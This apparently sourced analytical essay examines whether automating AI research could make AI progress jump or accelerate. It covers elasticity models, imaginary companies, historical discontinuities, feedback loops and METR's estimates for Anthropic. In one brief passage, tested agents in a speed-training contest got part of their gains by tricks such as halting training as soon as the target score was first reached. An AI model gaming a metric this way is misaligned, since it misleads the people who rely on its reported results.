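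That is a good reply, but the historical record is hard to interpret. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so measured algorithmic progress could have stayed fast as companies built larger models, even if a shortage of large experiments made new ideas harder to find. That source of progress would be missing if AI labour grew but compute didn't.

Davidson also argues that a low ceiling is implausible. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, and work on improvements that need little compute, and only one of these routes would have to work. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, so he puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. But this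 is mostly a judgement about what superintelligent researchers could do, and the five interviewees' estimates for researchers with ordinary human skills ranged from 1.5x to 20x.

He concludes that, within his range, the exact elasticity makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too strong. With equal weights, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of about 2.8x at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2x at an elasticity of 1, but with 1,000 times the labour the speed-ups are about 10x and 32x.

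In a note he describes as rough, Davidson estimates an overall 10–40% chance that software improvements will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In separate simulations with constant compute, Davidson and Houlden found that an initial speed-up above 3x was likely. They thought AI progress could be more than 10 times as fast on average over a year, but not 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

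Time could limit progress even with plenty of computing power. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Laboratories could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it isn't clear how much progress that would allow.

### Three imaginary companies

It may be easier to imagine a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers than one with a huge number of fast ones. In May 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, used this idea to compare three imaginary companies:

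| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a frontier laboratory | A normal mixture | Best human level |
| Working time | One week | One year | Fifty years |

Each company has the same total computing to use over its working time. AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

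Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same increase in speed and a larger increase in staff, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be hopeless and AutomatedCorp only a little better than NormalCorp needs to explain why the gains from faster and better researchers stop at about the level of today's humans. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as the median human one. These aliens might also assume that faster and better researchers would be of little use, and they would be wrong about researchers like NormalCorp's.

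The production function gives one possible explanation. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, a tenfold increase in labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and a tenfold cut slows it by the same factor. At any other elasticity, the two effects differ in size. At 0.5, the increase makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, while the cut slows it by a factor of 5.5. So SlowCorp could be nearly useless even if AutomatedCorp gained little from its extra labour.

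Giving labour and compute equal weights means assuming that they are about equally important today. This need not be a coincidence, because companies choose how much to spend on each and have an incentive to keep them in balance. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, where losing 99% of the water would ruin the crop but having 100 times as much would hardly help. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much for AI. The compute available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and neither labour nor compute had become the only thing holding back progress.

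One commenter on the essay objected that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in this way. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, so that it could run many experiments near those models' full size. He estimated that using a thousandth of the training compute would set it back about four years of algorithmic progress, which a fast enough laboratory could make up. The commenter doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, because it was too weak to show whether the method worked.

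Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for a normal training run. SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because today's methods don't suit those conditions. If AI research had always worked this way, researchers would have developed much shorter training runs and automated more of the routine testing. SlowCorp would then do better, and the gap between it and NormalCorp might be much less than tenfold. The commenter couldn't guess how much less, which is a problem for an argument that relies on good intuitions about SlowCorp.

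Greenblatt and Lifland also acknowledge that the two companies' changes in ability are asymmetric. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to their level. Raising everyone else matters less if those few already make most of the important decisions.

A rough calculation shows what a 20x speed-up would require. To allow for duplicated work, Greenblatt assumes that having 50 times as many researchers is worth only about 3.2 times as much labour. Since they also work 50 times as fast, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour. If its staff also get 3.4 times as much from each experiment, as the AI Futures Project's model implies for a laboratory that already has some excellent people, the speed-ups with equal weights are:

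| Elasticity | More and faster researchers | With better judgement as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 6.8x |
| 0.8 | 5.9x | 20x |
| 1 | 13x | 43x |

Greenblatt's guess therefore fits an elasticity of about 0.8 if better judgement is worth 3.4x. If a laboratory's best people already guide most of its work and better judgement is worth only 1.9x, the speed-up at 0.8 falls to about 11x. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory could get almost all of the 2x with ordinary AI researchers, and any further gain would have to come from better judgement or more compute.

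## Would progress jump when AI systems reach the level of the best researchers?

Even a very large speed-up could arrive gradually. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, two possibilities that people often confuse. A third possibility is a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Suppose a laboratory's models gain 15 points a year on some index. If it releases a model 45 points better than the previous day's, capability has jumped by three years' progress. If its models start to gain 45 points a year, the slope has changed. If the yearly gain grows from 15 to 20, 27, 36 and 48, the rise is steep but smooth and has no clear starting date.

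AI systems as good as the best researchers would make the pace of progress jump, but capability would only start rising faster from its existing level. Suppose such a system arrives on a Monday and makes progress 20 times as fast. On Tuesday the laboratory's models are hardly better than they were on Sunday, but a month later they have improved as much as they previously would have in 20 months. An outsider who sees a new model every six months would see ten years' worth of progress between releases, and could reasonably call that a jump in capability.

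### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. For example, suppose a measure was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the size of the jump is 95 years.

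AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, applied this method to 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. Many of those jumps broke from trends that were noisy or poorly documented. Twelve trends had a jump of at least 100 years that was a clear break, and ten events caused these jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in message speed.

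AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are much more common in its sample than in technology as a whole. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

Some of the jumps also depend on how one measures progress. The *Great Eastern*, a huge ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-than-exponential trend. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. Jumps of ten years or more occurred in 13 of 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, but in only two of six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day.

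Several of the trends changed slope, which is closer to what the argument about top researchers predicts. Measured against a single straight-line trend, no land speed record jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress, but the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. European book production doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years after it.

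AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in deep learning, but it could compare AlexNet with only two earlier years of competition results.

But ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. By METR's figures, the length of task that leading models can complete grew about 700-fold in the three years to 2025. Another three years' progress arriving suddenly would be an enormous change, but AI Impacts would not count it. The historical cases it collected are a good reason to doubt that AI will jump a century ahead of its trend. They are much weaker evidence against a jump of two or three years, which would be more than enough to prove right the people who expect a sharp change.

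### Thresholds and copies

The simplest reason to expect a jump is that ability may be worth little until it passes some threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a boat that slowly improves until it can reach the next island. Similarly, if only top-level ideas advance AI, a system just below that level would contribute little.

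In the apple-picking model by Cunningham and Shetty, a jump in progress would mean that most of the remaining apples hang at about the same height. Suppose 60 apples are out of reach of today's agents. If they are spread evenly over the next six generations of agents, each generation picks ten. If they all hang where only the sixth generation can reach, the first five pick nothing and the sixth picks all 60. The estimate that two ideas supplied 88% of the measured gain in training efficiency suggests that AI's apples come in bunches, but it doesn't show how high they hang, since nobody knows what level of AI system could have found the transformer.

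AI Impacts has an economic reply to the argument that progress would jump once AI passed some threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but much more expensive, and buyers would gain little at first. AI Impacts offers this as theory and doesn't know how well history supports it.

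Something similar could happen with AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that the first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of running AI models improves about fourfold a year, so 5,000 experts' worth of work would become 20,000 after a year and 80,000 after two, which is a steep rise but not an immediate one. They expect this early phase to be short, because AI systems would already be far better than people at many parts of the job.

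AI Impacts disputes the other common reason to expect a jump, which is that a laboratory can copy a top-level system as soon as it has one. It thinks this argument is confused because copying makes an existing jump bigger but can't create one. A company that writes a better audio player can install it on millions of machines at once, but those machines already have a slightly worse one. Likewise, a thousand copies of a new AI researcher would replace a thousand copies of the previous one.

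This reply works only if the previous system was already useful for research, which people who believe in an elite threshold deny. If they are right, copies of the new system are useful even though copies of the previous one were nearly worthless. The copying argument therefore depends on the threshold argument and adds little support of its own.

### The last tasks left to people

A third argument for a sudden change starts from Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the whole job goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99% instantly, the job goes a hundred times as fast. The table also shows the results if AI does its share 30 times as fast as people do.

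| Share of the work that AI does | In no time | 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 10x | 7.7x |
| 95% | 20x | 12x |
| 99% | 100x | 23x |
| 100% | No limit | 30x |

When AI does its tasks instantly, automating 90% of research tasks multiplies the pace of progress by ten, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again. If the automated share rises steadily, the pace will therefore seem to change little for years and then rise sharply.

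With AI that takes some time, as any real system would, there is less left to gain at the end. Taking over the last 1% raises the pace only from 23x to 30x. If people still do 10% of the work, taking that over raises it from 7.7x to 30x, nearly fourfold. In general, when AI works 30 times as fast as people and takes over a remaining share h in one step, the pace rises by a factor of 1 + 29h. The jump at parity with top researchers is then large only if people are still doing a good deal of the work just before it. (All these figures leave out time spent waiting for computing power.)

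The table also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Eth and Davidson say explicitly that once AI does 95% of the tasks, researchers will all move to the final 5%, which will get 20 times as much effort as before. But if the final 5% is choosing research directions, and only 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff can do that well, the other 980 can't help.

Suppose those 20 people already spend half their time choosing directions. If AI takes over everything else, they can at most double the time they spend on it, so the laboratory can go no more than twice as fast. A system as good as those 20 people would then let it reach 30 times its original speed, a fifteenfold jump in a single step. So the belief that a few people are irreplaceable does imply a jump, provided that no less capable system can take over any of their work choosing directions.

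That proviso is doubtful. Owen's interviewees spent little of their time on high-level thinking. If the 20 leaders are similar and spend a tenth of their time on it, they could speed up tenfold before it filled all their time. They also don't have to make every choice themselves, since an AI system with ordinary taste could throw out the plainly bad ideas, run small tests on the rest and bring them a short list.

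### Why the pace might bend instead

AI's skills are uneven, so by the time a system can do everything a researcher does, it will be far better than people at many parts of the job. AI Impacts compares this to self-driving cars. By the time they can handle every situation on the road, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety might suddenly improve. Research progress could jump in the same way if laboratories had to replace a whole researcher at once.

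People usually don't have to wait for AI systems to match the best researchers before using them for parts of research. Similarly, drivers have used computers to navigate for years without letting them steer, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. OpenAI's agents already write code and watch training runs while people choose the experiments. Part of whatever speed-up AI can bring to those tasks has already happened, so that part won't add to a jump in progress when AI systems reach the level of the best researchers.

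People can't easily benefit from an AI system's speed until the system can do the whole task. AI Impacts points out that a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely itself. In a laboratory, an agent might finish an experiment in an hour and then wait a day for a researcher to approve the next one. If the agent didn't need the researcher's approval, the cycle would fall from 25 hours to one. But managers could spread this gain over time by letting agents approve the cheapest experiments first and the most expensive ones last.

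The quality of decisions should also change gradually, because people will keep choosing until AI chooses better. Replacing the person in charge with an equally good AI system would not change the quality of decisions. Suppose a research leader has a taste of 3.7, on the AI Futures Project's scale where the median researcher is 1, and the best AI system starts at 2.4 and improves by 25% a year. If the laboratory always lets the better of the two decide, the quality of its decisions in successive years is 3.7, 3.7, 3.8, 4.7 and 5.9. Quality starts to rise, without a jump, when AI overtakes the leader, and most of the benefit comes after that.

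The pace of research at a laboratory with many decision-makers wouldn't even bend sharply. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI systems replace weaker researchers before stronger ones. If AI started at the median and gained one standard deviation of ability a year, research would speed up by 34% in the first year, 47% in the second and 55% in the third. If AI made the same total gain in three months, the rise would still be smooth in principle, but that would matter little in practice.

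*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, also expects no single recognisable event. It argues that the automation of AI research is in an important sense already happening, almost entirely out of public view, and that the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration. A bystander sees little difference between a car passing at 200 miles per hour and one at 300, but would notice a car that could fly. On this view, a visible break would come from a new kind of AI, not just from faster progress of the familiar kind.

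### How long does AI take to pass from ordinary to best?

Whether the rise feels sudden depends largely on how quickly AI moves through the range of human ability. In several games, it took decades.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956–61 | 1994 | 33–38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |

The dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The early dates are uncertain; the chess date, for instance, rests on a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source for its ratings. AI Impacts also found that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, but only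 three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying images.

For AI research, the question is how long it takes to get from competent to best, so beginners are the wrong starting point. Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points over the 49 years, or 43 a year. At that average rate, going from 2200, roughly professional level, to Garry Kasparov's 2851 would have taken about 15 years. Progress over this last stretch was much faster in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, and the world's top-ranked player 19 months later, in May 2017.

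Computer chess also shows no sign of a jump or a change in pace when programs reached the top human level. The best program was rated 2902 in 2006, when it passed the best human, and 3558 in 2020. That is a gain of 47 points a year, almost the same as the average before 2006, though ratings from different decades aren't strictly comparable. Chess programs don't write better chess programs, so this tests only whether the top human level is a natural barrier.

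Recent systems have moved through the human range faster. In programming contests, they went from the level of an average contestant to outscoring the best human team in about three and a half years. DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the human entrants in February 2022. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

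AI progress was even faster in mathematics. In 2021, researchers created MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language models at the time scored about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022 and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024, so models went from beating the student to beating the gold medallist in a little over two years.

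The Olympiad itself is much harder. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on its problems, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores of 35 within the normal time limit, though five human contestants got full marks.

Forecasting world events is closer to research, because a forecaster has to judge uncertain evidence and learns the answer only later. In 2024, the median forecast from a sample of the public still beat the best language models on ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute. By October 2025, the best model had overtaken the public but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. On the institute's trend line at that point, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, so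 they would again take about two years to go from below the public's level to that of the best humans.

AI Impacts argued that competing with humans isn't a real threshold because human skill varies so much, and that it would reconsider if the human range turned out very narrow. The range now looks narrower than the older games suggested, at least when measured in time. Crossing it in two to four years still gives a laboratory time to see the change coming and benefit along the way. But these tasks all have a clear score that developers could train for. Research taste has no such score yet, so AI might take much longer to cross that range, or might stay at an ordinary level and then cross it quickly once someone finds a way to measure it.

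### When does each improvement pay for a larger one?

Whether progress keeps accelerating once AI matches the best researchers depends on how much research each improvement in AI makes possible. If each improvement makes too little possible, AI systems could equal the best people at everything and still make slower and slower progress.

Eth and Davidson explain this with the example of a computer that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computer can run two AI researchers. By then the easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers.

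If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the researchers need 2, then 6, then 18 papers. With one, two and four researchers at work, these doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the researchers need 2, then 3, then 4.5 papers, and the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress keeps speeding up. In theory, it would become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would stop the acceleration at some point.

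The dividing line is whether the number of papers needed grows more or less than twofold each time. Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as running twice as many copies would. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software, and progress accelerates on its own. Each doubling then takes

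2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. To see why, note that total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of software, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, and twice as large a workforce supplies it.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling takes longer in the second case, software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. Progress at a laboratory could therefore speed up a lot when its AI systems match the best researchers, even if it doesn't keep accelerating afterward.

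Progress wouldn't jump when r passes 1 either. If r rose from just below 1 to 1.05, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the last, and the pace of progress would double after 21 doublings. A self-sustaining loop produces a steep but smooth rise, and Eth and Davidson say their analysis doesn't rely on a sudden leap in capability.

Eth and Davidson don't know which side of the line AI is on. For image recognition, they cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for chess programs is 0.8. Because these figures leave out many improvements in ability, they raise their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and a loop driven by software alone would not. Long training runs could also slow the loop, though they think developers could use part of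 each efficiency gain to shorten them. For example, a laboratory that made training 30 times as efficient could cut a two-month run to three weeks and still make the next system ten times larger.

The loop might also start to sustain itself before AI can do everything. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, meaning the percentage by which each quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Suppose people still do so much of the work that AI software 1% better adds only 0.5% to total research effort. If r is 1.4, the product is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, which is below 1, so the loop fades. Once better AI adds more than about 0.71% to research effort, the product passes 1, and that could happen while the best people are still ahead of AI at choosing experiments. If r is 0.7, the product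 stays below 1 even when AI does all the work. (The paper's rough estimate is that today's loops are not yet strong enough.)

### A loop driven by taste alone

The AI Futures Project describes a loop that needs neither more copies nor more computing power. Better software makes AI systems with better research taste, they get more out of each experiment, and this leads to better software. If the number of experiments stays fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

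S^(m − β)

where m is the number of times that AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. When m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas run out, and progress speeds up even though the laboratory runs no more experiments than before.

For example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one take 25% more effort. If each doubling also improves AI's taste by 30%, the next one takes 96% as long (1.25/1.30). If taste improves by only 15%, the next one takes 9% longer. The project estimates that one standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by about 1.55, so the 25% gain in taste needed to offset the extra effort is about half a standard deviation. The loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency raises AI's ability by more than that half a standard deviation.

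The argument about top researchers is more convincing here than for the loops that depend on numbers. As long as people are better than AI at choosing experiments, they make the most important choices, and better software doesn't improve their judgement. The loop can't run at full strength until AI has overtaken them. Matching the best researchers would therefore change how progress works. The trend in the pace would change at that point, but the pace itself wouldn't jump, and it would keep accelerating only if m is larger than β.

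Nobody has measured m well, and taste may not be a separate ability. METR's simpler forecasting model doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so the model has no stage at which AI can write all the code but still lacks the judgement to direct the research. With Eli Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 38% chance that taste alone would be enough to make progress accelerate. Many of the simulations in which taste alone wasn't enough still reached superintelligence quickly, helped by growth in computing power and by the large speed-up that automation had already brought.

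## Has AI progress sped up so far, and what do forecasters expect?

AI progress has already sped up once, around the end of 2024, and the change was probably caused by people rather than AI systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

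Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a set date. It fitted each one to only the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for faster progress predicted better than a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and all other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

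OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. By Clark's figures, leading models that year could manage tasks of about 40 minutes, so AI agents are very unlikely to have done much of the research behind o1. A new idea from people seems to have caused both a jump in AI capabilities and a lasting change in how fast they improve. Another change in the trend therefore wouldn't by itself prove that AI systems doing research had caused it.

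Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is an imprecise term. Over the same few months, developers also increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power models use for each answer, and we can't separate the effects of these changes with the data.

WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models against the checks. Progress on work that is harder to check, such as choosing research directions, may not have sped up as much, or at all.

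Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. If reasoning models simply moved AI onto a steeper line, the pace should now be steady, but on the other curves it keeps rising. In April, the data couldn't show which was right.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best evidence of a second speed-up. METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae, METR considers this figure very uncertain and thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

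The public part of METR's argument relies mostly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

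Anthropic had earlier estimated that its best models were improving by about 13.6 points a year, so 1.9 times that rate would be roughly 26 points a year. Naam reports Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the original index corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If Anthropic's points are about the same size, the time horizon's doubling time would have fallen from 4.4 months to 2.3 months.

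Anthropic's released models don't clearly show that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz says that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only one point above the trend.

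The case for a change of slope depends heavily on newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7x (in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5) to 1.9x (METR's estimate). Because the trend rests on a few recent points, the next model could easily change it.

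The choice of baseline matters too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The earlier period also begins six months before OpenAI announced o1, so it mixes the slow progress before reasoning models with the faster progress after them. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 8 points a year for the first six months of that period and 16 points a year for the other 13 months. The average is about 13.5 points a year, and 1.9 times that is 25.6, which is only 1.6 times the pace of the later months.

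METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could overstate the real improvement. But the estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more research tasks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it again calls this very uncertain. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, AI help alone would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

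Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration" is whether AI has doubled its pace of progress and kept it there. A figure of 1.8x falls just short, but the uncertainty is far too large to tell whether Anthropic has met the test. Applying the same 80% to METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives about 1.2x to 2.6x. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold is therefore plausible, but the public figures don't establish it.

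Even with training compute ruled out, Anthropic's researchers could have found unusually good ideas, as OpenAI's did with o1, or the company could have organised its work better. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It could check some of these possibilities because it had access to data on staff numbers, the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods and which employees were behind which advances. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from doing the same.

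I still give METR's judgement a good deal of weight. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning before, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research (METR, 2026). METR objected to the report's use of a small staff survey and its failure to consider how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

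METR seems to have found this kind of speed-up at Anthropic in November. The company's pace of progress roughly doubled while people remained in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant. If METR is right, the pace can change substantially before AI matches the best researchers, and it could change much more once AI does.

### What agents can do without people

In July, METR had tried to measure the contribution of AI agents more directly, using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on the same problem. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model.

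METR estimated that each 1% improvement in the public contest to train a small language model quickly took roughly $2,500 of human labour. This figure comes partly from interviews with two of the most active contributors, who had spent about 24 hours on each of six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution, then raised those estimates because they tended to be too low.

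Of the six models METR tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR reran it, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but its $3,300 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.3% (3,300/2,500). METR estimates that people put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest over two years. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had a minimal effect on progress in the contest.

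The horizon is also very sensitive to the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human improvements are cheap, people overtake the agents almost at once. If they are expensive, the agents remain more cost-effective for a long time. METR says it probably underestimated the human cost, because it couldn't count the earlier research that contributors drew on. But the agent runs also cost more than necessary. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had 32 chips available at all times, even when they didn't need them.

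Some of the agents' gains were not very useful either. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest relied on tricks such as stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target score.

Ten of the contest's 38 human contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up. This resembles the inequality people see among AI researchers generally, although the ten may simply have spent the most time on the contest. Each 1% improvement also seems to have taken about the same amount of labour as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If research always worked that way, ideas wouldn't get harder to find and the feedback loop would be much easier to sustain. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range.

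These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. The expenditure horizon measures only what agents do alone, but Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. An agent that rarely produces a good idea can still save a researcher days of coding. Anthropic's staff also had newer models than those in METR's July test.

### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

A faster pace doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress has become self-sustaining, which would require each improvement in AI to lead to another at least as large. Drawing on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Chan and colleagues say that the gains from AI help haven't reached that threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

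Naam thinks the threshold is much further away. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, eventually totaling 1.25%. The loop would then add 25% to progress from other sources, but it would fade without them.

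Naam and METR could both be right. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier one, while the strength of the loop depends on how much more a better model would help. Suppose AI now makes research twice as productive, and the next doubling of software efficiency raises that to 2.2x. Research effort then rises by only 10%, an elasticity of about 0.14. Multiplying this by 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate of r (the returns to research effort), gives a loop strength of about 0.2. If the same doubling instead raised AI's help from 2x to 3.3x, the strength would be about 1.

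Naam argues, in part, that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete about 80% of research tasks unaided only if the tasks would take a person roughly 15 minutes. Naam estimates from Epoch AI's index that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks 16 times as long, about four hours, at the same success rate. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

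A gap that large is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark scores as a measure of real research ability, but it is less informative about the pace of progress. If both figures doubled every four months, OpenAI's would take 16 months to reach four hours, and the gap would only be a delay. OpenAI's later figures show that its agents' success rates on longer tasks rose considerably between March and October, although Naam notes that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, which suggests little progress.

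METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration at Anthropic and found no sign of a serious one in the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### A forecast about parity

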